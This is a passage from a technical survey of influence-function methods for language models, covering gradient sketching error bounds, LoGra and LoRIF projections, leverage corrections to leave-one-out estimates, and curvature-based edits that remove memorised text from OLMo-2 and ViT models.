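
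In the example, the rank is 5,000 at any λ, but the effective dimension is much smaller.

| λ | Sharp directions | Middling directions | Flat directions | Effective dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 18 | 16 | 5 | 39 |
| 0.01 | 20 | 90 | 48 | 157 |
| 0.001 | 20 | 164 | 436 | 620 |
| 0.0001 | 20 | 178 | 2,400 | 2,598 |

Since the sketch acts like a sample of size m, we can also reuse the equation for effective damping, with m in place of N:

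κ = λ + (κ/m) × D(κ).

For a Gaussian sketch, the average sketched score is close to qᵀ(F + κI)⁻¹g. The factor κ/λ from the earlier formula does not appear here because we sketch the gradients as well as the curvature. Without damping, the equation for κ reduces to D(κ) = m, so an undamped sketch of size m acts on average like damping that gives an effective dimension of m. The next table gives the average weight of a flat direction.

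| Sketch size | No damping | λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 157 | 99 | 41 |
| 500 | 670 | 73 |
| 1,570 | 2,900 | 90 |
| 5,000 | 10,000 | 96 |
| No sketch | 10,000 | 99 |

With λ = 0.01, a sketch size of ten times the effective dimension gives a weight within 10% of the correct one, even though the sketch size is less than a third of the rank.

Hu and colleagues also prove that the bound can't be improved in general for Gaussian sketches. Their worst case is a matrix with k eigenvalues equal to λ and the rest much smaller or zero, which has an effective dimension of about k/2. With probability at least 3/80, the sketch distorts this k-dimensional block by at least ½√(k/m). The error appears for a gradient along the most distorted direction, which depends on the sketch. For a pair of gradients chosen before the sketch is drawn, a first-order calculation gives an error with a standard deviation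 of at most about 0.35/√m on the theorem's scale, once m is well above the effective dimension.

That scale makes the theorem weak for flat directions, because it uses undamped self-influence. A gradient of length 1 along a flat direction has an undamped self-influence of 10,000, but with λ = 0.01 its damped self-influence is 99. Even ε = 0.01 would allow an error of 100, and the theorem would require a sketch of about C × 1.6 million dimensions to guarantee that bound.

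### A sketch for each Kronecker factor

K-FAC's curvature is A ⊗ S, so a natural sketch is P_A ⊗ P_S, which LoGra uses. Without damping, exact preservation requires P_A to have at least as many rows as the rank of A, and P_S at least as many as the rank of S. Because the two ranks multiply, extra rows in one factor can't make up for too few in the other. If A has full rank, no compression of the activations is exact. LoGra's default of 64 rows per factor is far too few for any wide layer whose covariances have high rank.

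With damping, the sizes that suffice are

m_A ≥ C × (D_A + log(1/δ)) / ε² and m_S ≥ C × (D_S + log(1/δ)) / ε².

Here D_A is the effective dimension of A at damping λ/‖S‖, and D_S is the effective dimension of S at damping λ/‖A‖, where ‖·‖ is the largest eigenvalue. These are the smallest dampings on each factor when we add λ to the product A ⊗ S.

The rows of a Kronecker sketch are not independent, so the earlier proof does not apply directly. Hu and colleagues split the total distortion into a part from P_A, a part from P_S and a product of the two, and bound each.

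The total sketch size is m_A × m_S, so it grows as 1/ε⁴ instead of 1/ε². If D_A and D_S are both 50, ε is 0.1 and we ignore the constants, each side needs 5,000 dimensions and the total is 25 million. An ordinary sketch of a matrix with an effective dimension of 2,500 would need 250,000. In the example layer, 5,000 is more than the 4,096 inputs, so a sketch large enough for the guarantee would not compress the activations.

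These two theorems assume that the curvature equals A ⊗ S. LoGra usually inverts the full covariance of its projected gradients, which also includes dependence between activations and output gradients.

### Leakage from new queries

If F is the covariance of the training gradients, every training gradient lies in the span of F, but a query gradient generally has a part, q⊥, perpendicular to that span. This part should contribute nothing to the score, because the damped inverse of F never mixes the span with directions outside it. A sketch does mix them, because perpendicular vectors are only nearly perpendicular after projection. Hu and colleagues call the resulting error "leakage".

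For k queries, they prove that if

m ≥ C × (r + log(k/δ)) / ε²,

then with probability at least 1 − δ the leakage for every query is at most

ε ‖g‖ ‖q⊥‖ × (1/λ + 2‖F‖/λ²).

Without damping, the bracket becomes one over the smallest nonzero eigenvalue. The proof shows that the sketch nearly preserves lengths within the span and keeps each q⊥ nearly perpendicular to the span. Together, these facts limit the leakage. The version for Kronecker sketches replaces r with the ranks of A and S for the two sides, and covers query gradients that are a single outer product.

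Even with damping, the required size again depends on the rank, and the bound is very loose. In the example with λ = 0.01, the bracketed term is 20,100, but no unsketched score between gradients of length 1 can exceed 100. The bound is useful only if ε is below 0.005, which would require about C × 200 million dimensions.

The leakage itself is probably much smaller. With a Gaussian sketch, Pq⊥ is independent of everything else in the score, so the leakage averages zero and its standard deviation is at most about ‖g‖‖q⊥‖/(λ√m), regardless of rank. For m = 500 in the same example, this is about 4.5, compared with the maximum score of 100.

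The theorems also leave out the case where researchers fit the curvature on a small part of the training set, as EK-FAC studies often do. Many of the training gradients they score will then also have a part outside the span.

### Tests and the order for choosing λ and m

Hu and colleagues tested the theory with logistic regression and a small multilayer network on MNIST digits, and with ResNet-9 on CIFAR-2 images. Each experiment used 5,000 training and 500 test examples, so the rank of the empirical Fisher was at most 5,000. They repeated every measurement with five random sketches.

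The eigenvalues fell quickly, so the effective dimension was far smaller than the rank at moderate λ. The 95th percentile of the error, measured on the theorem's scale, began to fall once m was about as large as the effective dimension. Leakage also shrank quickly as m grew.

A small sketching error did not guarantee good attribution. Raising λ always makes the sketch's job easier, but LDS was typically best at an intermediate λ. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend this order:

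1. With a large sketch, try a range of λ on a small validation set and keep the one with the best LDS, or whatever measure matters for the task.
2. Keep that λ and increase m until it is a sufficiently large multiple of D(λ). In their experiments, a multiple between 10 and 100 was enough.

Choosing λ with a small sketch would mix the effects of λ and sketch size, because a small sketch already adds damping. Setting the sketch size to 10 to 100 times D(λ) also limits the savings. When D(λ) = 157, the sketch size is between 1,570 and 15,700, and the upper end is three times the rank. Choosing λ also requires retrained models if the measure is the linear datamodeling score (LDS).

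### Sketch noise and sampling noise

None of these theorems contains N. They compare the sketched scores with the scores that F would give, but F is an estimate, so even a perfect sketch would reproduce all of F's errors. In *Cross-Modal Latent Influence*, a sketch with 32 rows would be enough to preserve every undamped score in the span exactly, even though the estimate from 32 gradients was nearly useless. Differences between the five sketches in the tests also show only sketch noise, because all five used the same 5,000 gradients.

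A researcher can measure sketch noise by redrawing P with the same fitting text, and sampling noise by refitting on new text with the same P. In a split-half test, both halves should share one P. Averaging scores over several sketches would reduce sketch noise but would not remove the extra damping from a small sketch or any error in F.

Projection reduces sampling noise. If P is chosen without looking at the data, the true covariance of the projected gradients has dimension m, so the aspect ratio is m/N instead of d/N. For the example layer and 5,000 sequences, LoGra's default lowers the ratio from about 13,400 to 0.82. The estimate is still poor. Without damping, scores from two independent fits would have a correlation of only 1 − 0.82, or 0.18. Raising the correlation to 0.9 would take about 41,000 sequences, or a sketch of 500 dimensions with the same 5,000 sequences.

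Projection loses signal from flat directions. Suppose the spectrum with 5,000 directions is now the true covariance, and N is 10,000. Without damping or projection, scores from two fits have a correlation of 0.5. A sketch of size 500 raises this to 0.95, but cuts the weight of flat directions from 10,000 to about 670. Damping the unprojected covariance with λ = 0.0013 would give directions the same relative weights on average, with a correlation of 0.98 between fits and no sketch noise. So damping is the better way to control sampling noise when it is feasible to use the full covariance. Projection is useful because this usually isn't feasible for a large layer.

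In practice researchers combine projection with damping, which matters more as m/N rises, as Wang and colleagues found for TRAK.

### Choosing which directions to keep

A random sketch mixes all directions together, but a projection can instead keep chosen directions. Choe and colleagues argue that damping already reduces the influence of small eigenvalues, so projection can be seen as a stricter form of damping. They therefore offer a second form of LoGra, which projects activations and output gradients onto the top eigenvectors of A and S.

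*Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (Heo, Rosser and Kim, 2026) proves which directions are best to keep when the queries are unknown. They are the top eigenvectors of the covariance of the training gradients after each gradient is multiplied by (F + λI)^(−1/2). Keeping them minimises the squared error for the worst query of a fixed size, averaged over training examples. The remaining error is the sum of the discarded eigenvalues.

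If the training gradients have covariance F, those eigenvalues are σ/(σ + λ), and their sum is the effective dimension. In the example with λ = 0.01, keeping the 200 sharp and middling directions and dropping the other 4,800 removes 48 of the 157 effective dimensions, or about 30%.

The average over training examples doesn't show how much this method harms results for rare subjects. At λ = 0.1, the rare direction in the earlier example, which only one sequence in 10,000 used, adds just 0.001 to the effective dimension, so this method would drop it early, whereas damping would have kept it.

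Choosing directions from data also reintroduces sampling error. For models from the OLMo 2 family, Heo and colleagues keep 262,144 EK-FAC directions per layer, then find the top eigenvectors within them from 10,000 conversations. With about 26 dimensions per conversation, the weaker eigenvectors could be quite inaccurate.

Heo and colleagues also tested whether to correct for curvature before or after projection. On a model with 7 billion parameters, they applied an EK-FAC correction to the gradients before LoGra's projection, then compared the resulting rankings with those from uncompressed EK-FAC. Ordinary LoGra, which estimates curvature after projecting, generally produced rankings closer to those from uncompressed EK-FAC. They suggest that a covariance fitted after projection can account for correlations among the remaining coordinates.

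### LoRIF and larger projections

A larger projection makes every stored gradient longer, and the covariance grows with the square of the projection size. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) reduces the size of both. It starts from LoGra's projected gradient, which is a small matrix for each layer, and stores a low-rank approximation of it. It then finds the top r directions of all the projected gradients together and uses curvature only in those directions. It gives the remaining directions a weight of 1/λ, as though their curvature were zero, so they still contribute a plain dot product.

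Li and colleagues trained GPT-2 small on 232,585 sequences and measured LDS with 100 random halves of the data. The next table shows the results as they compressed each side of a layer less. The dimensions are for the largest layers, which have 2.4 million weights each.

| Compression per side | Projected dimension | Dimension/N | LDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 times | 2,304 | 0.01 | 0.137 |
| 16 times | 9,216 | 0.04 | 0.214 |
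| 8 times | 36,864 | 0.16 | 0.312 |
| 4 times | 147,456 | 0.63 | 0.388 |

The first three rows are for LoGra. The last row uses LoRIF's curvature with 16,384 directions and stores the projected gradients in full. Uncompressed EK-FAC reached 0.394 but took 20 hours to answer 487 queries because it recomputed the training gradients. LoRIF with low-rank gradients took less than five minutes and scored 0.343.

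In this range, the extra signal from a larger projection outweighed any extra sampling noise, even with only 1.6 sequences per dimension. Damping probably helped. Limiting the number of directions may have helped too, although raising that limit from 4,096 to 16,384 improved LDS from 0.353 to 0.388. Li and colleagues also based λ on the top eigenvalues alone, which makes the damping heavier than LoGra's, so the experiment doesn't show what a larger projection would do at a fixed λ.

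LDS took too much compute for larger models, so Li and colleagues trained each model for one step on the top-ranked examples and measured how much the probability of the query's text rose. For OLMo-3-7B, the increase was 0.99% with LoRIF and 0.55% with LoGra, and LoRIF used less than half the storage. For Apertus-70B, the increase was 0.39% with LoRIF and 0.18% with LoGra.

In a smaller experiment, Li and colleagues trained GPT-2 small on 1,024 sequences, removed 50 of them one at a time and averaged the effects over 50 random seeds. In the largest layers, LoGra's projected gradients had 36 times as many dimensions as there were sequences, and LoRIF's had 144 times as many. The scores still had average rank correlations with the measured effects of 0.36 for LoGra and 0.40 for LoRIF. The comparison did not include plain dot products, so it is unclear how much of that agreement came from the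 curvature estimate.

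## When the training set is smaller than the parameter count

Influence functions can be badly wrong even when researchers know the training curvature exactly. Deleting a training example changes the curvature, but the influence formula keeps the old value. The difference hardly matters when examples far outnumber parameters. When there are about as many parameters as examples, or more, a single example can supply much of the curvature in some directions.

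### Leverage in ridge regression

Ridge regression is linear regression with a penalty on large weights. It is a useful test case because the effect of a deletion has an exact formula. Suppose example j has inputs xⱼ and target yⱼ, and training minimises

½ Σⱼ (yⱼ − xⱼᵀθ)² + (λ/2) ‖θ‖².

The curvature is H = Σⱼ xⱼxⱼᵀ + λI, a sum over the training examples rather than an average. Now delete an example with inputs x and residual r, where the residual is the target minus the model's prediction. At the fitted parameters θ₀ the full loss has zero gradient, so the loss on the remaining examples has gradient rx. That remaining loss is quadratic with curvature H − xxᵀ, which puts its minimum at exactly

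θ₀ − r (H − xxᵀ)⁻¹ x.

The influence formula gives θ₀ − r H⁻¹x instead. To compare them, define the example's leverage as h = xᵀH⁻¹x. Multiplying out shows that (H − xxᵀ)H⁻¹x = (1 − h)x, and therefore

(H − xxᵀ)⁻¹x = H⁻¹x / (1 − h).

The true change in the parameters is the influence formula's prediction divided by 1 − h, where h is the example's leverage. If the example's target rises by 1, the model's prediction for that example rises by h, which lies between 0 and 1.

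Suppose an example has a single nonzero input, equal to 1, that no other example uses. Its target is 6 and λ is 1. The curvature for that input's weight is 1 + 1 = 2, so the leverage is 0.5. The fitted weight is 3, which leaves a residual of 3. The influence formula predicts that deleting the example will lower the weight by 3/2 = 1.5. The weight actually falls by 3, to zero, because only the penalty still acts on it. The formula predicts half the true change because it divides by the original curvature of 2, but the curvature after deletion is 1.

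The error in a predicted loss can be even larger. Deleting this example raises its own squared error from 9 to 36, an increase of 27, but the influence formula predicts an increase of 9. Under the general expressions in *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining* (2026), dividing by 1 − h raises the prediction to 18. The remaining 9 of the increase is a second-order term in the loss.

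The error can change a ranking only when examples differ in leverage. For example, if two examples have influence scores of 3 and 2 and leverages of 0.1 and 0.5, their true effects are 3.3 and 4, so the scores rank them in the wrong order.

The training examples' leverages sum to the effective dimension of the training curvature, so the average leverage is the effective dimension divided by the number of examples n. Without a penalty, and with n at least as large as the number of parameters d, this average is d/n. If d exceeds n, every leverage h typically approaches 1 as the penalty λ goes to zero. The model then fits every example almost perfectly, so each residual r approaches zero and the influence formula predicts that no deletion has any effect. The true effects don't vanish, because they depend on the ratio r/(1 − h), and r and 1 − h shrink together.

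*Influence Is the Target-Response Jacobian Times Residuals* (Geertsema and Geertsema, 2026) describes a related problem with using influence scores to predict the effect of changing a training target. For common losses such as squared error, the score equals the prediction's sensitivity to that target times the residual. A well-fitted example has a small residual, so its score can be near zero even if changing its target would change the prediction a lot.

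### Why a larger fitting sample does not help

The correction does not depend on N, the size of the sample used to fit the curvature. Even if researchers fit the curvature on the whole training set and obtain H exactly, the influence formula's estimate is still too small by a factor of 1 − h.

Fitting the curvature estimate on unlimited new data would not help, because it would converge to the curvature of the whole population. Cui (2026), in *Influence Diagnostics in High-dimensional M-estimation*, explains why this is the wrong target. The effect of deleting a training example converges to a function of that example alone when there are many more examples than parameters, but it also depends on all the other training examples when the two numbers are comparable.

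In linear regression with Gaussian inputs, no penalty and twice as many training examples as parameters, nearly every leverage is close to 0.5, so the exact training curvature gives scores that are half the correct size but in nearly the right order. By the formulas in the section on sample covariances, the population curvature also gives scores that are half the correct size on average, but they correlate with the true effects at only about 0.71. The population curvature leaves out the chance correlations in this training set, which affect how the retrained model responds.

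Leverage is separate from the noise in a curvature estimate fitted on a small sample. Fitting the estimate on more data reduces that noise, but leverage falls only with more training examples or a stronger penalty.

### Newfluence

Zou, Auddy and colleagues (2025), in *Newfluence*, extend the ridge result to generalised linear models, in which the prediction depends on a weighted sum of the inputs. Logistic regression is one example, and its leverage is

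h = p(1 − p) xᵀH⁻¹x,

where p is the predicted probability. Examples that the model classifies with great confidence have low leverage, because p(1 − p) is close to zero.

The theorem assumes Gaussian inputs, a smooth convex loss and a smooth, strongly convex penalty, with n and d growing in a fixed ratio. Under these conditions, the influence score equals the true effect multiplied by (1 − h), plus a smaller error. The Newfluence method takes one Newton step toward the minimum of the loss without the deleted example, using the curvature of that loss, and then evaluates the query's loss at the new parameters. The step needs no new matrix inversion because it equals the influence formula's step divided by (1 − h).

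Zou and colleagues tested this on simulated data with logistic ridge regression. Using 500 training examples and 1,000 parameters, they removed each example in turn, retrained the model, and compared the actual effects on 100 test points with the predicted effects. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if every pair of training examples is in the right order and 0 if the ranking is no better than chance.

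| λ | Average leverage | Kendall's tau, influence | Kendall's tau, Newfluence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The results were almost the same with half or twice as many examples and parameters. With light regularisation, influence scores were on average only about a third of the correct size, but 94% of pairs were still in the right order (tau = 0.88). High leverage is therefore a serious problem for measuring how much an example mattered but a milder one for ranking examples, at least with data this uniform.

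### Rescaled influence functions

In *Rescaled Influence Functions*, Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) tested the same correction on real data, which are less uniform. To estimate the influence of a group of examples, they divided each example's influence by 1 − h and added the results. They used logistic regression on fixed features, mostly taken from pretrained networks, for five classification tasks in images, text and audio. The training sets ranged from slightly fewer examples than features (1,800 and 2,048, for photographs of dogs and fish) to about five times as many examples as features.

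In the experiments, between 0.1% and 5% of the training set was removed, chosen at random, by similarity or by predicted influence, and the model was then retrained. The rescaled scores usually matched the true effects closely, while ordinary influence scores were usually too small. The ordinary scores were less accurate with fewer examples and more accurate with a stronger penalty.

Rubinstein and Hopkins also explain why scores that are too small can still rank groups well. If most examples have similar leverages, all the scores shrink by about the same factor. One exception was a task with pictures of cats and dogs, where the groups chosen by different methods needed such different corrections that influence scores sometimes put them in the wrong order.

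In another test, researchers added a mislabelled image to the training set and predicted the effect of removing it. Ordinary influence scores tended to underestimate that effect. This matters because people often use attribution to look for such unusual examples.

The theorem compares the rescaled scores with a single Newton step that removes the whole group at once. It assumes that the loss is convex, that no example supplies nearly all the curvature in any direction, and that different examples barely overlap after correcting for curvature. For Gaussian linear regression, the two predictions agree well if the group is much smaller than n/√d. With n = 10,000 examples and d = 2,500 parameters, n/√d is 200.

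Near-copies violate the assumption about overlap. Suppose the example with a target of 6 appears twice. The fitted weight is then 4, and each copy has a residual of 2 and a leverage of 1/3. Deleting one copy lowers the weight by 1, as the rescaled formula predicts. Deleting both lowers it by 4, but the rescaled scores add up to only 2. Each copy's leverage is low because the other copy supports the same prediction.

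### How the error grows with dimension and group size

In their later paper on Newton steps, Rubinstein and Hopkins work out how fast these errors grow. Their general theorem shows that a minimum lies close to the end of the Newton step, requiring only that the remaining loss be strongly convex near that point and that its curvature change slowly during the step. Earlier proofs needed strong convexity over a much larger region, a condition that logistic regression often doesn't meet.

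They then analyse logistic regression with Gaussian inputs. For a random group of k examples, they prove that, up to logarithmic factors, the Newton step's error is about kd/n², and its difference from the influence prediction is about

(k^(3/2) d^(1/2) + k^(1/2) d^(3/2)) / n².

These expressions are easier to interpret relative to the change itself, which is about √(kd)/n. The relative error of the Newton step is then about √(kd)/n, and that of influence is about

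(k + d)/n = k/n + d/n.

The term d/n is the average leverage, and k/n is the share of the data removed. The k/n term appears because deleting 5% of the examples at random lowers the curvature by about 5% in every direction. Rubinstein and Hopkins therefore propose a second correction, multiplying by n/(n − k). In tests with simulated data and film reviews, correcting for both effects was about as accurate as the Newton step. The second correction would not change an LDS score whose random subsets are all the same size.

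The proof requires the number of deleted examples, k, and the number of parameters, d, to be far below √n, where n is the number of training examples. In this range, a single deletion has very little leverage. With a million examples and 100 parameters, the relative error of the influence estimate is about 0.01%. Rubinstein and Hopkins expect similar scaling for random groups outside this range but have not proved it for models with as many parameters as examples.

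### The distribution of effects across a training set

Cui covers the case where the number of examples n and the number of parameters d are comparable, and studies how the effect of deleting an example varies across the training set. The model is linear with Gaussian inputs, a smooth convex loss and a ridge penalty. An example's effect is n times the squared distance the fitted parameters move when it is left out of training. As n and d grow in a fixed ratio, the distribution of these effects approaches a limit that can be computed numerically.

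For squared loss, each effect in the limit behaves like a constant times the square of a standard normal variable, and the constant is proportional to the model's test error. The top 10% of examples then account for about 44% of the total. For logistic regression, Cui's calculated distribution agreed well with simulations that had 4,000 parameters and 8,000 examples. Examples near the boundary between the classes had the largest average effects.

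Cui also trained small networks on handwritten digits and chest X-rays, kept their features fixed and fitted a linear classifier on top. Adding artificial examples changed the test error much as the theory predicts. But the theory gives a tail that falls quickly, whereas Grosse and colleagues found power laws for individual queries in language models. These results don't directly contradict each other because they use different measures, but Gaussian inputs probably make leverage look more even than it is in text.

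### From linear models to deep networks

The algebra applies to a network if we treat the network as linear in its parameters near θ₀, which is the approximation behind the Gauss–Newton matrix. *Approximating Full Conformal Prediction for Neural Network Regression with Gauss-Newton Influence* (2025) uses this approach to predict the effect of adding a training example. Its update includes the new example's curvature, which amounts to dividing by 1 + h instead of 1 − h.

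In a language model, the leverage h is a matrix, because each passage involves many predictions and each prediction has many possible tokens. The total leverage over all outputs and training tokens still cannot exceed the number of parameters. For a model with 7 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens, the average is at most 0.007 per token. But a passage of 2,000 tokens could have a total of 14, so its leverage might be near 1 in a few directions. High leverage is a greater concern in fine-tuning, where a few thousand examples may adjust billions of parameters and only damping, early stopping or similar restraints keep leverage low.

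Leverage also affects the PBRF, because fully deleting an example under its objective removes that example's curvature. For a linearised network, the same correction therefore applies, with damping included in h. Suppose one passage in a million has a gradient component of 1 along some direction and the rest have none. The curvature there is 0.000001. With λ = 0.0001, the leverage is about 0.01, so the influence formula is almost exact for the PBRF. It would not be almost exact for retraining without the penalty, because the passage would have leverage near 1 in that direction.

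TRAK leaves out the leverage correction. Park and colleagues suggest that including it might help outside classification. But a correction computed from compressed gradients would measure leverage in the compressed model, which averages at most the projection size divided by the number of training examples. The full network's leverage could be much higher.

*Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (Tong, Zou and colleagues, 2026) analyses the version of TRAK that includes the leverage correction. It finds that the leave-one-out step adds little error, while linearising the model and projecting the gradients can each add errors as large as the effect itself. This supports the correction but suggests that correcting for leverage alone would not make TRAK accurate. The paper's main theorems cover only networks with one hidden layer and fewer parameters than examples.

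Nonconvexity is another obstacle. For a deep network, Rubinstein and Hopkins can show that a minimum exists near the Newton step, but not that training would find it. *Revisiting inverse Hessian vector products for calculating influence functions* (2024) says that leave-one-out retraining is not a well-defined objective for deep networks, and cites evidence that influence functions match retraining less well as networks become wider and deeper. Rising leverage could contribute to this, but so could differences in initialisation and training time.

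Researchers could use the PBRF to separate these causes. They could compare the effect of slightly reducing an example's weight with the effect of deleting it. If deletion had more than a proportional effect, the cause would have to be leverage or the network's nonlinearity, because both runs would start from the same parameters and use the same penalty.

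## Explanations read from the eigenvectors of the covariances

Some researchers explain models with the estimated covariances themselves, not their inverses. They treat the eigenvectors of A and S as the parts of a layer and study what those parts do. Their conclusions depend on how well a finite sample can recover the eigenvectors, or at least the groups they belong to.

### Splitting a weight matrix by curvature

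Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, used this approach to find where models store text that they have memorised word for word. Earlier studies found that the loss on a single memorised example is sharply curved, because small changes to certain weights stop the model from reproducing it. Merullo and colleagues argue that averaging over many examples reverses this pattern. Each memorised passage relies on its own directions, which hardly matter for other text, so those directions look flat on average, while directions that many passages share remain sharper.

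For a weight matrix W, the method works as follows:

1. Run the model on a sample of text and estimate A and S, using labels drawn from the model's own predictions.
2. Compute the eigenvectors pⱼ of A, with eigenvalues aⱼ, and the eigenvectors qᵢ of S, with eigenvalues sᵢ.
3. Write W as a sum of components cᵢⱼ qᵢpⱼᵀ, where cᵢⱼ = qᵢᵀWpⱼ. Each component responds to the part of the input along pⱼ and produces output along qᵢ.
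4. Rank the components by their K-FAC curvature sᵢaⱼ. Keep the largest until they account for a chosen share of the total curvature, and set the other cᵢⱼ to zero.

In the two-by-two example from the first section, the K-FAC eigenvalues were 8, 2, 2 and 0.5. The largest is 64% of the total, so a threshold of 60% would keep that component and remove the other three.

Merullo and colleagues studied OLMo-2 language models with 7 billion and 1 billion parameters, estimating A and S from about 20 million tokens in sequences of 512. They also trained ViT-Base, an image classifier with 86 million parameters, and gave random labels to 10% of its training images so that it had to memorise them. For this model they estimated A and S from 10,000 images, taking one activation vector and one gradient from each.

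Before making any edits, the team compared the strength of activations along different eigenvectors for memorised and ordinary text. At layer 22 of the 7-billion-parameter model, activations were 23% stronger for memorised text along the bottom half of the eigenvectors and 26% stronger for ordinary text along the top tenth. This test used only the eigenvectors of A, although the team ordered them by K-FAC curvature.

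### What the edits removed

For the 7-billion-parameter model, the team edited two of the three feed-forward matrices in layers 23, 24 and 25, keeping 60% of the curvature in each. They then gave the model the first 64 tokens of memorised training passages and checked whether it produced the next 48 exactly. In a second test, they asked it for the last eight tokens of each of 512 historical quotes.

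They compared the edit with two others. The first, BalancedSubnet, uses examples of text to forget and learns which weights to switch off. The second removes the smallest components of W's singular value decomposition (SVD), which depends only on the weights. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

| Edit | Training passages recited | Quotes recited | Perplexity |
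|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.0 |
| K-FAC | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.8 |
| SVD | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.5 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.6 |

The K-FAC edit affected some abilities much more than others. Accuracy stayed at 95–106% of its original level on logical reasoning and 93–99% on questions with the answer in a supplied text. It fell to 74–86% on recalling facts from memory and 66–74% on mathematics. On one word problem, the edited model wrote out the same reasoning as before but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260.

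Accuracy fell most on rare facts. It fell by 78% for naming a company's chief executive but hardly changed for some common relations, such as a country's largest city. This gives some experimental support to the earlier argument that rare knowledge can depend on flat directions, which heavy damping suppresses.

In the image classifier, the edit cut recall of the random labels from 81.6% to 3.5%. The model then gave the true label for 66.5% of the randomly labeled images, up from 10.5%, and its accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%.

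The language-model results are weaker evidence for the covariance eigenvectors in particular, because the SVD edit did about as well on the larger model. With 512 quotes, the difference between 16.1% and 17.5% could easily be chance. K-FAC had a clearer advantage on the smaller model, which recited 27.7% of the quotes after the K-FAC edit and 39.6% after the SVD edit. K-FAC also did better on images, where the SVD edit restored 58.9% of the true labels and raised accuracy on new images only to 67.8%. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the SVD may work because a layer's strongest singular directions line up with the main directions of its inputs, but they did not test this directly.

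The method also needs some examples of memorised text. The team used a small set of them to choose which layers to edit and how much to remove, according to *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, a summary by Goodfire, the interpretability company where they work. The quotes are the cleaner test because the team kept them for validation.

### The Davis–Kahan bound

Sampling theory gives different answers for single eigenvectors and for groups of them. In the spiked model, one direction stood out from a flat background, but real spectra have many eigenvalues close together. Let θ be the angle between an eigenvector of the true covariance Σ and the matching eigenvector of the estimate Σ̂. Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, prove that

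sin θ ≤ 2‖Σ̂ − Σ‖ / gap,

where ‖·‖ is the operator norm and the gap is the distance from the true eigenvalue to its nearest neighbour. The original 1970 theorem by Davis and Kahan used a gap that mixed true and estimated eigenvalues, which made it harder to apply.

A similar bound holds for the span of the top k eigenvectors, which is the set of all their linear combinations. *Robust and Differentially Private Principal Component Analysis* (2025) gives a version in which θ is the largest angle between the true and estimated spans. The gap in this version is between the kth and (k+1)th eigenvalues, so the bound doesn't depend on the gaps among the top k eigenvalues.

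Suppose a 1,000-dimensional covariance has true eigenvalues of 10 and 9.9, and the other 998 are 1. With 10,000 independent, normally distributed samples, the operator-norm error of the sample covariance is about 1.1.

| | Top eigenvector alone | Span of the top two |
|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalue gap | 0.1 | 8.9 |
| Upper bound on sin θ | 22 | 0.25 |
| Typical angle | About 30° | About 7° |

A sine can't exceed 1, so a bound of 22 gives no information. The top eigenvector alone is in fact unreliable here. The sample variances along the top two directions each have a standard error of about 0.14, so in 31% of samples the direction with the smaller true variance has the larger sample variance. In those samples, the estimated top eigenvector is closer to the true second one. The plane containing both directions is easy to find, because each has about ten times the variance of the background.

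### When there is no wide gap

The activation spectra described earlier fall smoothly, so a cut between high and low curvature usually has no wide gap. The Davis–Kahan bound is then too pessimistic, because it combines the largest possible error with the smallest gap. Jirak and Wahl (2018), in *Relative perturbation bounds with applications to empirical covariance operators*, give a sharper result that uses all the gaps. For normal data, the squared length that eigenvector j loses to the others is, to first order, about

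(1/N) Σₖ σⱼσₖ / (σⱼ − σₖ)²,

where the σ's are the true eigenvalues and the sum leaves out k = j. In the example, the pair 10 and 9.9 contributes 9,900/N, so it would take about a million samples to bring this loss down to 1%.

For a group of eigenvectors, only pairs with one member inside the group and one outside contribute to the loss, because mixing within the group cancels out. In *Perturbation bounds for eigenspaces under a relative gap condition* (2018), Jirak and Wahl show that for power-law spectra the total loss from the top k eigenvectors grows roughly as k² log k / N. The average loss per eigenvector is therefore about k log k / N, whereas the leakage from the kth eigenvector alone, estimated earlier, grows as k²/N.

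In the larger OLMo-2 model, the team edited matrices with 4,096 inputs and 11,008 outputs. If the token correlation is 0.1, as in an earlier example, 20 million tokens are equivalent to about 384,000 independent ones. The aspect ratio is then about 0.01 for A and 0.03 for S. If A's eigenvalues follow a power law with exponent 1.2, only about the first 130 eigenvectors would lose less than a tenth of their squared length. The 410th would mix thoroughly with its neighbours, but the span of the top 410 (the top tenth) would lose only about 0.6% on average.

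That last figure is a rough estimate, because the theorem requires k log k to be small compared with √N, which isn't true here. The theorem also requires a finite moment of order slightly above four, which heavy-tailed gradients may not have.

### Conclusions that need single directions

The main claims by Merullo and colleagues depend only on separating high from low curvature. Their activation test compares broad bands of eigenvectors, and their edit removes a large group of components. The edit keeps a different number of input eigenvectors for each output eigenvector, but this number changes gradually along the spectrum. If noise mixes two neighbouring output eigenvectors, the edit should still keep nearly the same part of W.

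Removing components also needs much less accuracy in the eigenvalues than inverting them. Suppose a direction matters for one sequence in 10,000. The fitting sample of about 39,000 sequences should contain about four such sequences, but it could easily contain two or eight. This fourfold range would change an undamped influence score by up to a factor of four. The edit would remove the direction in either case, because it is very flat. Merullo and colleagues warn that their smallest eigenvalues may be numerically inaccurate, but say this does not affect the edit.

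A claim about a single component would need much more evidence than a claim about a group. Someone might find that one qᵢpⱼᵀ far down the spectrum responds to a poem, and conclude that the model stores the poem there. If the components were estimated again from a new sample, that one would probably be a different mixture of its neighbours. The poem might still depend on low-curvature components as a group, but the label would apply only to the basis fitted to the first sample. Merullo and colleagues don't label single components this way.

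The image classifier is a stricter test of sample size than the language models. Its feed-forward layers have widths of 768 and 3,072, so with 10,000 images the aspect ratios are 0.08 and 0.31. K-FAC still did better than the SVD on this model. This suggests a fairly noisy basis can still separate memorised labels from general ones, although the comparison also depends on how well the team tuned each edit.

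### Refitting on fresh text

Merullo and colleagues varied the model, the layers and the share of curvature kept, and they trained image classifiers with different amounts of weight decay. None of these changes isolates the effect of sampling error, and they do not report repeating the analysis with a second fitting sample.

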